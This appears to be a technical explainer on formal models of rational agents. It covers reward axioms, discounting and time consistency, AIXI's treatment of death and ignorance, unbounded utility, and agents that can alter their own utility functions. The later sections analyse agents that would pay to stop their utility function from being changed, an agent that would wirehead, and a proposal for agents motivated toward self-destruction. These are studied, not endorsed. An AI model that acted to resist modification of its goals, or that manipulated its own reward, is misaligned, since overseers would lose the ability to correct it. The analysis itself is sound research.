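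Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened. Assigning the −10, for example, requires remembering the earlier 10. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when the reward can depend only on the latest observation and action, a pair they call a transition. This requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, under which putting the same transition *t* in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1.

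For example, suppose γ is always 1 and compare two coin tosses. In the first, the robot makes either two deliveries or a single idle step. In the second, it makes one delivery either way, followed by an idle step if the coin lands heads. The axiom requires the robot to be indifferent, since the tosses differ only in whether the extra delivery comes before another delivery or before the idle step. If the robot had to guarantee at least one delivery, it would prefer the second toss and so violate the axiom.

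Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a utility function of this form represents them:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here *r*(t) is the reward for the transition and *h* is the rest of the history. If γ is always 1, the agent maximises the plain sum of rewards. This case also covers maximising the average reward over an unending life, because a policy with a higher average eventually has a larger sum. If γ is always 0.9, the agent uses ordinary discounting. If γ is 0 after certain transitions, rewards after them don't count, as when a game ends.

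Because γ can depend on the transition, this form is more flexible than the sums discussed so far. It can represent, without added memory, the goal of delivering at least one copy. A successful delivery has a reward of 1 and a γ of 0, and a failed attempt has a reward of 0 and a γ of 1. Any history with a success then has a utility of 1, and further successes add nothing.

The formula cannot represent the goal of delivering at least two copies. A single success and a single failure both fall short of the goal, so they have the same utility. The formula must then give two successes the same utility as a success followed by a failure, although only two successes achieve the goal. In general, an earlier transition can weaken or remove a preference between two futures, but it cannot create or reverse one. The diner's preferences require a reversal, because the diner prefers pizza to pasta on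 most evenings but prefers pasta just after eating pizza. Recording earlier deliveries and meals in the state solves both problems.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest experience. In one example, an agent must take different actions in two states, but it does not matter which action it takes in which state. The right action in one state therefore depends on what the agent does in the other. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does. They are useful because a designer may not notice that a simple-sounding task needs memory.

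Adding memory does not help when a goal violates the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when an agent maximises one quantity subject to a limit on another. Suppose the robot must maximise deliveries while keeping the expected number of accidents at or below 0.5. A fast plan gives 10 deliveries and one accident, and a slow plan gives 6 deliveries and none. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the robot prefers the slow one. But choosing between the plans by coin toss gives 8 expected deliveries and 0.5 expected accidents. This is within the limit, so the robot prefers the coin toss to the slow plan. The independence axiom forbids this combination of preferences.

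The limit also makes the robot abandon its plan. If the coin selects the fast plan, the expected number of accidents rises to 1, and the robot will then prefer to switch to the slow plan. A designer could avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount of utility for each accident, but then there would be no strict limit on accidents, and enough extra deliveries would justify any number of them.

### Time consistency

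An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to carry out its earlier plan when the time comes, provided it has learned nothing unexpected. Discounting can make an agent time-inconsistent even if its instantaneous utility function never changes.

Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent divides each utility by an amount that grows in proportion to the delay. In the simplest version, the weight is 1/(1 + delay). Suppose such an agent can have a utility of 10 at step 5 or 15 at step 7. A second agent faces the same choice but uses exponential discounting, with a factor of 0.9 per step:

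| Time of evaluation | Hyperbolic: 10 at step 5 | Hyperbolic: 15 at step 7 | Exponential: 10 at step 5 | Exponential: 15 at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 5.90 | 7.17 |
| Step 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| Step 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.15 |

At step 0 the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 15. By step 2 it is indifferent between the two, and at step 5 it takes the 10. The exponential agent never changes its mind. Each step that passes increases both values by the same proportion, so the 15 is always worth 1.215 times as much to it as the 10.

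People often resemble the hyperbolic agent. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter also mention two justifications for exponential discounting besides consistency, which are that it matches a fixed interest rate and that it suits an agent with a constant chance of dying at each step.

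The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind if the weight of a utility depends only on its delay. Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age, as when people become less short-sighted as they grow older. Let *d*ₖ(t) be the weight that the agent gives at step *k* to utility at step *t*. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each *k*, there is a number αₖ such that

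dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every t from k onwards

In other words, the agent may scale all its remaining weights by the same factor, but it may not change the ratio between any two of them. In the example above, the hyperbolic agent initially gives step 7 three quarters of the weight of step 5, but only a third once step 5 arrives. It will therefore reverse its choice whenever the later prize is between 1.33 and 3 times as large as the earlier one. Any change in the ratio between two weights causes such a reversal for some pair of prizes.

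Strotz's result follows from how delays shrink as time passes. Two steps now at delays of 1 and 2 will be at delays of 0 and 1 one step later. If weights depend only on delay, consistency requires the ratio between the weights for delays of 0 and 1 to equal the ratio for delays of 1 and 2. The same argument applies to every later pair, so each extra step of delay must reduce the weight by the same factor.

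The general condition also shows that the shape of the hyperbolic curve does not cause the reversal. Suppose an agent always counts delay from step 0, so that utility at step *t* has a permanent weight of 1/(1 + t). At every step until it has to choose, it will value the 10 at 1.67 and the 15 at 1.88, so it will wait for the 15. This agent is time-consistent even though it violates stationarity, because at step 0 it would prefer 10 immediately to 15 two steps later. Stationarity concerns how an agent's preferences at one time depend on the dates of the options, while time consistency requires that its preferences between options at fixed dates stay the same as time passes. An agent that satisfied stationarity at every moment would still be inconsistent if its discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.5 along the way.

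### Horizons that move

A fixed horizon, such as step 100, is time-consistent because every step up to the horizon always has weight 1 and every later step always has weight 0. Many agents instead look a set number of steps ahead, so their horizon moves forward at each step. This discounts by delay but not exponentially, so Strotz's result implies that it can cause reversals.

Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme case. An agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize grows while the agent waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next one. At the first step, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to collect the prize at the next step, so it never collects it.

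An agent with a horizon fixed at step 10 would wait until then and collect 10/11. An agent that discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step, because at the start it values that plan at 0.61, compared with 0.60 for collecting at the second step and 0.58 at the fourth. The moving horizon fails because the weight of the third step rises from 0 at the start to 1 one step later, while the weight of the second step stays at 1.

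AIXI can have the same defect. A comment on Heinisch's post points out that if AIXI's horizon moves, it plans each step as if it would keep the present horizon for its next decision, although it will then look further ahead.

Agents with moving horizons are still common, often because their designers lack the computing power to look further ahead. Programs for games like chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in such programs, probably because few games reward delay as the growing prize does. Some tasks have a natural end. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* describes a robot that plans ahead to the moment it delivers a cup of coffee, without knowing how many steps that will take. This horizon depends on an event, so it does not recede as the robot approaches it.

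A moving horizon also does little harm if it is far enough away. With a discount factor of 0.9, steps more than 50 ahead have only about 0.5 per cent of the total weight, so ignoring them will seldom matter much. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that an agent's loss from changing its plans, measured by its initial weights, cannot be much larger than the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Small rounding errors in an exponential discount factor therefore cannot cause a disaster like the endless wait for the prize.

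### Planning around later reversals

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. At step 0, the hyperbolic agent values waiting for the 15 about 0.21 more than taking the 10. If it predicts that it will take the 10 at step 5, it should be willing to give up to about 0.21 of immediate utility for a lock that forces it to wait.

Where no lock is available, the agent can treat its later selves as other players in a game, each making one choice by its own weights. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At the first step, the agent can take 4 and end the game, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at the second step between 3 immediately, and 1 immediately followed by 3 at the third step. Its initial weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so it values the options as follows:

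- Taking 4 at once: 2 × 4 = 8
- Taking 1, then 3: 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5
- Taking 1, then 1, then 3: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9

An agent that expected to follow its own plan would continue, aiming for 9. At the second step, however, its weights for the remaining steps will be 3 and 1, so it will value an immediate 3 at 9 and the alternative at 6. It will take the 3 and end up with only 5 by its initial weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at once.

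Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under mild conditions, there is at least one stable policy, meaning one from which no single self has a reason to depart. There may be several. In the case of the growing prize, an agent should wait if it expects its next self to collect, and collect now if it expects its next self to wait. One stable policy therefore collects at any odd-numbered step and earns 1/2, while another collects at any even-numbered step and earns 2/3. The first self would prefer the policy that earns 2/3, but in general the selves may disagree about which stable policy is best. Lattimore and Hutter know of little work on how the selves should settle on one, and regard this as a further reason to give an agent time-consistent discounting from the start.

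## Death and unending futures

The rules for adding up utility assume that every step of a life supplies something to add. This assumption can fail for AIXI, because some programs in its mixture halt or enter an endless loop, and so stop producing percepts after finitely many steps. AIXI cannot exclude these programs because of the halting problem, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will produce any more output. Even after a million operations without a percept, a program might still produce one.

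As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Suppose programs with 60 per cent of the weight predict that the parcel robot will see a red door next, programs with 30 per cent predict that it will not, and the other 10 per cent have stopped. A probability of 0.1 is then missing. Mathematicians call a probability assignment with such gaps a semimeasure, and the missing amount after history *h* and action *a* is

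L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ξ(e | h, a)

The agent's choices can depend on how its designer interprets this gap.

### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the gap as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. By their definition, an agent dies when the environment returns no percept. Its policy then has nothing to respond to, so the agent cannot act again.

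They prove that death in this sense has the same value as entering a state where the reward is zero at every later step, whatever the agent does. The missing 0.1 of probability adds nothing to the expected reward, just as a 0.1 chance of zero reward would add nothing. AIXI therefore treats death as worth zero, although its formula has no term for death.

Whether zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose the robot can work for ten more steps at a reward of 0.6 each, for a total of 6, or drive down the lift shaft immediately and get 0. It will keep working. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, working is worth −4 and the shaft is still worth 0, so the robot drives down the shaft. Martin and colleagues prove both cases for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, and at least one action has a value other than zero, the agent avoids any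 action that leads to certain immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

The subtraction would not affect the agent's choices if the agent could not die. If every possible life lasted ten steps, subtracting 1 per step would lower every total by 10 and leave the ranking unchanged. But a life that ends after three steps loses only 3, so the ranking can change when some lives end early. The designer could restore the original choices by also giving −1 for every step after death. This requires adding an explicit death state to the model, because the model otherwise represents death as missing probability, which has no reward attached to it.

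Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety mechanism. An agent with such rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Designers would not have to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get around. The proposal is tentative, and they acknowledge that an agent seeking its own death would be dangerous and that giving it a fairly safe means of self-destruction would be hard. Self-destruction would also have to be difficult enough that the agent did some useful work first, but not so difficult that it might become dangerous before it succeeded.

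### What a survivor learns about risk

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but its evidence is biased because it only observes its own survival. Suppose the true environment kills AIXI with probability 0.1 at every step. AIXI's hypotheses also include a safe version of this environment, in which death is impossible and the probabilities of the other outcomes are scaled up to sum to 1. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the ratio of the risky version's weight to the safe version's by 0.9. After 50 steps, the ratio is about 0.5 per cent of its starting value.

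Only the robot's own death could be evidence for the risky version, and the robot cannot learn from that. The wrecks of other robots would not help it choose between the two versions, because the safe version predicts the same wrecks. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death, along the path it actually takes, tends to zero however high the true chance is.

This confidence need not extend to actions that the agent avoids. If the only danger is a cliff and the agent never jumps, the risky and safe versions predict its experience equally well. Their relative weights therefore stay the same, and the agent may go on believing that a jump would kill it. An agent that regularly takes real risks and survives becomes more confident than one that avoids them.

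### Missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over histories. Some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the designer must now decide what utility to assign to a history that stops.

They give an example with two actions. The safe action always earns a reward of 1. The risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of 1/2 that the history stops before the reward arrives. The weights of the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under the risky policy, the reward at step *t* has a weight of 1/2ᵗ and arrives with a probability of 1/2ᵗ, so the policy is worth

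2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

An agent that treats the missing probability as death therefore prefers the safe action. But a designer might think a stopped program has merely failed to make a prediction. Solomonoff normalisation, one remedy, gives the missing probability to the programs that still make predictions. The risky action then earns 2 at every step for certain and is worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, so the agent takes it every time.

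Wyeth raises two objections to the death reading in an informal post, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. First, AIXI's mixture assigns most of the probability of a history stopping to points that are simple to describe. The machine's destruction may be one such point, but many others have nothing to do with danger. Second, AIXI could predict that its machine will be destroyed without predicting that its percepts will end. As a dualistic agent, it might predict that its camera images will stay blank forever and its motors will no longer respond.

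Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about how the history continues. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability among the possible continuations, and values a policy at the lowest expected utility that any of these distributions gives it. The result is called a Choquet integral. Wyeth pictures a malevolent being named Murphy, who decides where the missing probability goes.

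How much harm Murphy can do depends on the lowest possible reward. If the possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst he can do is give the agent 1 at every step after the program stops. The agent then gets at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. It gets an extra 1 at each step before the program stops, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The risky policy is therefore worth 4/3, more than the safe one. If a reward of 0 is possible, Murphy chooses that instead, and the value falls back to 2/3.

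| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Redistributed to the remaining predictions | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the usual value whenever there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and one is 0. Under these conditions, the worst continuation of a history is zero reward forever, which adds nothing, the same as death.

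The ignorance reading also removes the reversal that Martin and colleagues found. Suppose the lowest possible reward is 0, and the designer then subtracts 3 from every reward. The safe action now earns −2, the risky one earns −1, and the lowest possible reward is −3. Under the death reading, the safe policy is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent switches to the risky policy. Under the ignorance reading, they are worth −2 and −7/3, and the agent still prefers the safe policy because the reward in Murphy's worst continuation has also fallen by 3.

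It is less clear why an ignorant agent should assume the worst. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for it, and thinks that treating the missing probability as unallocated somewhat supports normalisation. In limited defence of pessimism, a commenter on his post argues that AIXI can't optimise what it knows nothing about, so results there will probably be about average, which is much worse than what AIXI achieves where it can plan. This would justify expecting mediocre results, but not Murphy's, which are the worst possible. Wyeth also points out that the mixture contains short programs that behave normally until some simple history occurs and then produce the worst possible percepts. By similar reasoning, it may also contain short programs that then produce the best possible percepts, so this doesn't clearly favour pessimism either.

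The Choquet integral has a computational advantage over the death reading. If a non-negative utility function and the environment's probabilities are both enumerable, meaning that a program can approach them with estimates that never decrease, then the integral gives the best policy an enumerable value too. Under the death reading, the designer can assign any utility to a history that stops, and the value may then fail to be enumerable even if those utilities are computable. This is because the chance that a history stops is the probability left over after all its continuations, so estimates of it fall as more programs print their next percept. Enumerability does not make the agent computable, because a program cannot calculate from rising estimates how much further they will rise, so it may be unable to determine which of two policies is better.

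In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth calls it an early conference paper without complete proofs and writes that its implications for rationality need further study.

### An agent with no best policy

A life that never ends causes a different problem, because the agent may have no best policy. Suppose an agent that cannot die may press a button once, and it gives every step the same weight and has no horizon. Pressing at step *n* earns 1 − 1/*n*, and never pressing earns nothing. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, but pressing at step 11 earns about 0.909, and each later step is better still. Choosing the step at random does not help, because the expected reward is still below 1 and pressing at some sufficiently late step earns more.

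Unlike the agent with a moving horizon that kept postponing its growing prize, this agent is time-consistent, but it has no best plan even at the start. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) considers giving the agent a finite lifespan and then lengthening it, and sums up the result by saying that immortal agents are lazy. With a lifespan of *m* steps, the best policy is to press the button at step *m*. As *m* grows without limit, the press moves later, and in the limit the agent never presses and gets zero.

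A designer could settle for any policy whose utility is within 0.01 of the unattainable 1, which would allow pressing at step 100 or later. But the agent would have to commit to one such policy, because if it chose again at every step, it could postpone the press forever.

Averaging the rewards over an endless life can also fail because the average may not exist. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps and so on. Its average reward so far is 1/3 at the end of each run of zeros and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of ones, so the average never converges.

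Wyeth and Hutter prove that their generalised AIXI has a best policy if its utility function is continuous. Continuity here means that a long enough beginning of a history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired precision. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because even after a million steps without a press, the utility could still be 0 or almost 1, depending on what the agent does later.

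The proof relies on there being only finitely many actions and percepts, and so only finitely many ways to respond during the first few steps. In an endless list of better and better policies, infinitely many must agree on the first step, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. Following the agreed responses at every step defines a limiting policy. If utility is continuous, this policy's value is at least the limit of the values in the list. For the button, the limiting policy is never to press, and its value drops to 0 because utility is not continuous.

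A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because late rewards have little effect. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.999, a whole life is worth at most 1,000, and everything after the first 10,000 steps adds at most about 0.05. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists whenever rewards are bounded in this way and the weights of all the steps have a finite sum. With this discount factor, the agent should press the button at step 32, which is worth about 0.94 when discounted to the start.

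A best policy can exist and still be impatient. Hutter points out that exponential discounting has a roughly fixed effective horizon, about 10 to 20 steps for a factor of 0.95, and that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. He suggests weights that fall more slowly, such as 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) for step *k*. An agent with these weights looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, and it remains time-consistent. But it is very short-sighted at the start of its life, and would press the button at step 2 for a reward of only 1/2.

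### Unbounded utility

Expected utility can also fail to exist because some possible futures are too good. The problem arises when an agent considers every computable environment and there is no upper limit on utility. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves this under three main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and a program can calculate a lower bound on each of these probabilities.
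- Utility depends only on the endless sequence of the agent's percepts.
- For any number, however large, some finite string of percepts guarantees a utility above it, and a program can find such strings.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), similarly finds that the expected utilities of computable utility functions converge exactly when the functions are bounded.

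The proof works because short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose a program needs 60 bits to specify the number 10^(10^10), which has about ten billion digits. Those 60 bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of about 10¹⁸. Multiplying a utility of that size by the weight therefore removes only about 18 of its ten billion digits.

De Blanc generalises the argument by letting B(n) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints. This function exceeds any computable function infinitely often. For each record-setting program, he constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen and then supplies percepts whose utility is at least the record. The lower bounds on these environments' probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, so probability times utility is at least 1 infinitely often. A sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite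 value.

The parcel robot's experience can't rule these environments out, because they all agree with its history. They also ignore its actions, so they contribute equally to the expected utility of delivering a parcel and of driving into a wall. Comparing the two policies in each environment separately cancels these contributions. But the sum of the differences need not converge either, because other short programs give the enormous utility only if the robot turns left, or only if it turns right.

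### Making the sum converge

Bounded utility is the simplest solution, according to de Blanc, and it guarantees that every expected utility is finite. Mennen assumed a bound for the same reason. The drawback is that very large gains must eventually add little utility. Suppose the utility of delivering *n* parcels is *n*/(*n* + 100), which can never reach 1. Ten thousand deliveries have a utility of 0.990, and a million have a utility of 0.9999. The robot would prefer a guaranteed ten thousand deliveries to a 98 per cent chance of a million, which has an expected utility of only 0.980. A different bounded function could make the robot more willing to take this gamble, but the robot would still reject similar gambles with larger numbers of deliveries.

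Discounting bounds total utility only if the utility of each step is also bounded. If each step has a utility of at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total utility of a life cannot exceed 10, and the theorem does not apply. But if the utility of a step is unbounded, a program can supply an enormous amount at the next step, before discounting has any effect. AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards are bounded and it either discounts them or has a finite horizon.

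Another solution is to drop the assumption that utility depends only on percepts, which de Blanc calls perhaps the most questionable in the paper. The theorem then no longer applies, but whether expected utility converges still depends on the utility function. De Blanc thinks it may be possible to extend the argument to some utility functions that don't depend only on percepts.

He also mentions restricting the set of environments and using an uncomputable utility function. For example, the utility of a sequence of percepts could be the length of the shortest program that produces it. This function is unbounded, yet the expected utility of any policy is finite. Only long programs can produce high-utility sequences, so utility cannot grow faster than the programs' weights shrink. It is hard to see how a designer could express an ordinary goal this way.

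*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* instead represents very large utilities with non-standard numbers, which include infinite quantities that can be added, multiplied and compared. Utilities can then be infinite but still bounded. For instance, a long and happy life could have infinite utility and also be the best possible outcome. If utility had no upper limit, then for any probability, however tiny, there would be some prize so good that an agent would give up the long and happy life for that chance of winning it. However, if the long and happy life has infinite utility, any chance of it, however small, is better than any outcome of finite utility, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

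Non-standard numbers alone do not fix de Blanc's sum. Suppose successive programs contribute 1 to the total for turning left, 2 to the total for turning right, 4 to left, 8 to right and so on. The direction that the latest program favours is always ahead. Left leads by 1 to 0 after one program, right leads by 2 to 1 after two, and left leads by 5 to 2 after three. With non-standard numbers, one can continue the sum to an infinite position in the list and get a definite infinite total for each direction. But left has the larger total if that position is odd and right does if it is even, and nothing in the agent's beliefs or utility function determines which position to use.

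## Which utility function judges the future when it can change

Suppose an agent's utility calculator might start computing a different function halfway through the agent's life. The agent could judge tomorrow by the function it has today, the one it will have tomorrow, or the one it will have at the end of its life. Which action is best can depend on which of these functions it uses.

### Actions that select a utility function

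In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action also selects the agent's next utility function:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is a world action, such as driving north, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function for the next step. A history is now the sequence ǎ₁u₂e₁ǎ₂u₃e₂…

Each utility function assigns every step a number between 0 and 1, which can depend on world actions and percepts but not on which functions the agent has selected. The agent's beliefs about its next percept don't depend on those selections either. A utility function that penalised every modification would also penalise useful ones, such as replacing the agent's code with a faster version that makes the same choices. It would be hard to write a penalty that exempted all such cases and no others.

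Hibbard had earlier used policies that return both an action and the next policy to follow, and Everitt and colleagues include a similar model alongside their main one. The agent in such a model cannot have every policy as an option. A policy assigns an option to each history, so two options and two histories already allow four policies, and there are always more policies than options. Everitt and colleagues therefore name only some of the policies, using names such as computer programs, and leave out the rest. Utility functions avoid this problem because they score only world actions and percepts. Choosing a utility function is also almost as flexible as choosing a policy, since any policy over world actions maximises some utility function over histories.

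The model exaggerates what an agent can do by assuming that the agent can adopt any utility function at any step and knows what each one would lead to. This makes it a demanding test of whether an agent would leave its function alone, because an agent that refrains when every modification is available would also refrain when only a few are. The assumptions are a bigger problem in a proof that an agent would change its function, because a real agent would first have to discover how.

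The model also keeps fixed the rule by which the agent uses its current utility function to make a choice. The four agents below differ in that rule, so selecting a new utility function does not turn one kind of agent into another.

### Two gaps in the formula

The formula for the expected utility of an action was

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) × [u(hae) + γ × V(hae)]

If the action can change the utility function, both terms in the square brackets become ambiguous. The *u* could be the function the agent has now or the one it is about to adopt. *V*, the value of what follows, depends on whether the agent will choose its later actions with its present policy or an altered one.

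Suppose the parcel robot can replace its delivery function with one that rewards patrolling the corridors. The delivery function gives 0.6 to a step spent delivering and 0 to a step spent patrolling. The patrol function gives 0 to delivering and 0.8 to patrolling. After the change, a typical step could have any of these values:

| Function that scores the step | If the robot delivers | If the robot patrols |
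|---|---|---|
| Delivery function | 0.6 | 0 |
| Patrol function | 0 | 0.8 |

If the robot judges by the delivery function and assumes that it will keep delivering, it values the step at 0.6, the same as if nothing had changed. If it judges by the delivery function but predicts that it will patrol, it values the step at 0. If it judges by the patrol function, it will also plan to patrol, so it values the step at 0.8. In this last case, the robot's plan matches what its altered policy will do, so predicting its actions from either gives the same result.

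### Four agents

Everitt and colleagues define three agents, called ignorant, hedonistic and realistic, by filling the gaps in different ways. Heinisch had described two of them in her 2012 post, along with a fourth, the hindsight agent, which judges everything by its last utility function. Each agent maximises the expected value of a sum, which runs from the present step onwards for the first three and covers the whole life up to the horizon for the hindsight agent. In the formulas below, *t* is the present step, *h*ₖ is the history up to the end of step *k*, and *u*_end is the hindsight agent's utility function at the horizon.

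| Agent | What it adds up | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Name in Heinisch's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | γ^(k−t) × uₜ(hₖ) | Its current one | Agent 1 |
| Hedonistic | γ^(k−t) × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | Either; its plans agree | Agent 2 |
| Hindsight | u_end(hₖ) | Either; its plans agree | Agent 3 |
| Realistic | γ^(k−t) × uₜ(hₖ) | The ones its later functions will produce | Agent 4, from the comments |

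The ignorant and realistic agents have the same sum and differ only in their predictions of their own behaviour. In both, the subscript *t* stays fixed as *k* increases, so the agent scores every future step with its current utility function. In the hedonistic agent's sum, the subscript increases with *k*, so the agent scores each step with the utility function it has at that time. The hindsight agent's sum has no discount factor because Heinisch's agents use a horizon instead.

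Only the hindsight agent has to consider past steps when it chooses, because adopting a new utility function changes the value of everything it has already done. The other three agents cannot change the scores of earlier steps, so those scores never affect their choices.

Heinisch pictured the utility function as a screen that might display different goals at different times. She rejected Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities that it will predictably pass up, and Agent 3 because it would wirehead whenever it could. That left Agent 2, and she invited readers to find its flaws. One commenter replied that Agent 2 would try to end up with large, easily satisfied utility functions. Another proposed Agent 4, which evaluates the future with its current function even though it knows that a different function will make the later choices. Heinisch at first thought this was equivalent to Agent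 2. After several corrections to the formula, she accepted that it was different and wrote that it was no longer really AIXI but that she liked it.

The commenter described Agent 4 as a set of agents, one for each utility function, that use game theory with each other. An agent with changing discount weights can plan around its later selves in the same way, but Agent 4's later selves disagree about what is good as well as how much weight to give each time step. The calculation is laborious because a later self's action depends on everything that happens before its turn, so the agent needs a separate prediction for every possible history. With 5 actions and 20 percepts, it needs 100 predictions for the next step and 10,000 for the step after it.

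### A two-step game

Another commenter on Heinisch's post made the difference concrete with a game. The agent sends A or B at the first step, and A or B again at the second. Between the two steps, a program replaces the agent's utility function. The agent knows in advance that this will happen and cannot influence it. The two functions score the complete game as follows:

| Actions | First function | Later function |
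|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

The ignorant agent expects to send A twice and get 10, so it sends A. At the second step it has the later function, which gives −1 for another A and 10 for B, so it sends B. The function it planned with gives A followed by B a score of −1, the worst available.

The realistic agent works backwards from its later self's choice. If it sends A, its later self will send B, because the later function then assigns 10 to B and −1 to A. If it sends B, its later self will also send B, because the later function then assigns 1 to B and 0 to A. Its real options are therefore A then B, and B then B. Its first function assigns these −1 and 1 respectively, so it sends B and gets 1.

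The hindsight agent judges the whole game by the later function. It plans to send A and then B, does so, and gets 10 by that function. Its actions are the same as the ignorant agent's, so someone who saw only the moves could not tell the two apart, even though the ignorant agent ruined its own plan.

A hedonistic agent would also send A and then B, because all the utility arrives at the end, when the later function is in place. It differs from the hindsight agent if the first step has a score of its own. Suppose the first function also gives an immediate 12 for opening with B, which the agent counts before the program runs, and the later function gives no such bonus. The hedonistic agent then values opening with B at 12 + 1 = 13 and opening with A at 10, so it opens with B. The hindsight agent opens with A, because it uses only its last function, which doesn't include the bonus.

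Now suppose each agent can pay to stop the program, in the original game without the bonus:

| Agent | Value if the function changes | Value if it stays the same | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 10 (expected), −1 (actual) | 10 | 0 |
| Realistic | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Hindsight | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The ignorant agent expects a utility of 10 whether or not its function changes, so it gives up nothing to prevent the change, even though the change lowers its utility by 11 according to its first function. The hindsight agent also gives up nothing, because it will get 10 according to its last function, whichever function that is.

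How much the realistic agent would give up to stop the program depends on how likely it thinks the change is. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the program running. Sending A is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − *q* = 10 − 11*q*, while sending B is worth 1 whether or not the program runs. If *q* is below 9/11, or about 0.82, the agent sends A and would give up at most 11*q* to stop the program, which is 5.5 when *q* is one half. If *q* is above 9/11, the agent sends B and would give up at most 9.

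A realistic agent would give up just as much for a lock that forced it to send A at the second step as it would to keep its utility function. With the lock in place, the agent would still get 10 by its first function even if the program replaced that function. In this game, the agent values keeping its function only because the function controls its later choices.

The hindsight agent's figure of 0 is less secure, because it comes from comparing a 10 from one function with a 10 from another. Suppose we double every score in the later function. This doesn't change the preferences the function represents, the realistic agent's predictions, or the amount it would give up. But the hindsight agent can now get 20 if the change goes ahead and only 10 if it doesn't, so it would give up as many as 10 points to make sure the program runs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to prefer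 either scale. The choice of scale is therefore arbitrary, yet it affects the hindsight agent's decisions whenever the agent can influence which function it ends up with. If it can't, the scale doesn't matter, because the agent uses only one function.

The commenter asked whether an agent based on AIXI would be clever enough to start with B, and Heinisch thought it would not, because AIXI's formula assumes that the agent is not part of the environment. She suggested that an approximation of AIXI might eventually favour programs that contain a simplified model of the agent, and so learn to predict the agent's altered choices, but she was unsure that this would work.

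### The Simpleton Gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a more tempting kind of change, called the Simpleton Gambit. A Nobel Prize winner whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal for ever, whichever you choose, but you will become "as intelligent as a stone". In the models, an agent that accepts becomes a simpleton that takes the same default action at every later step.

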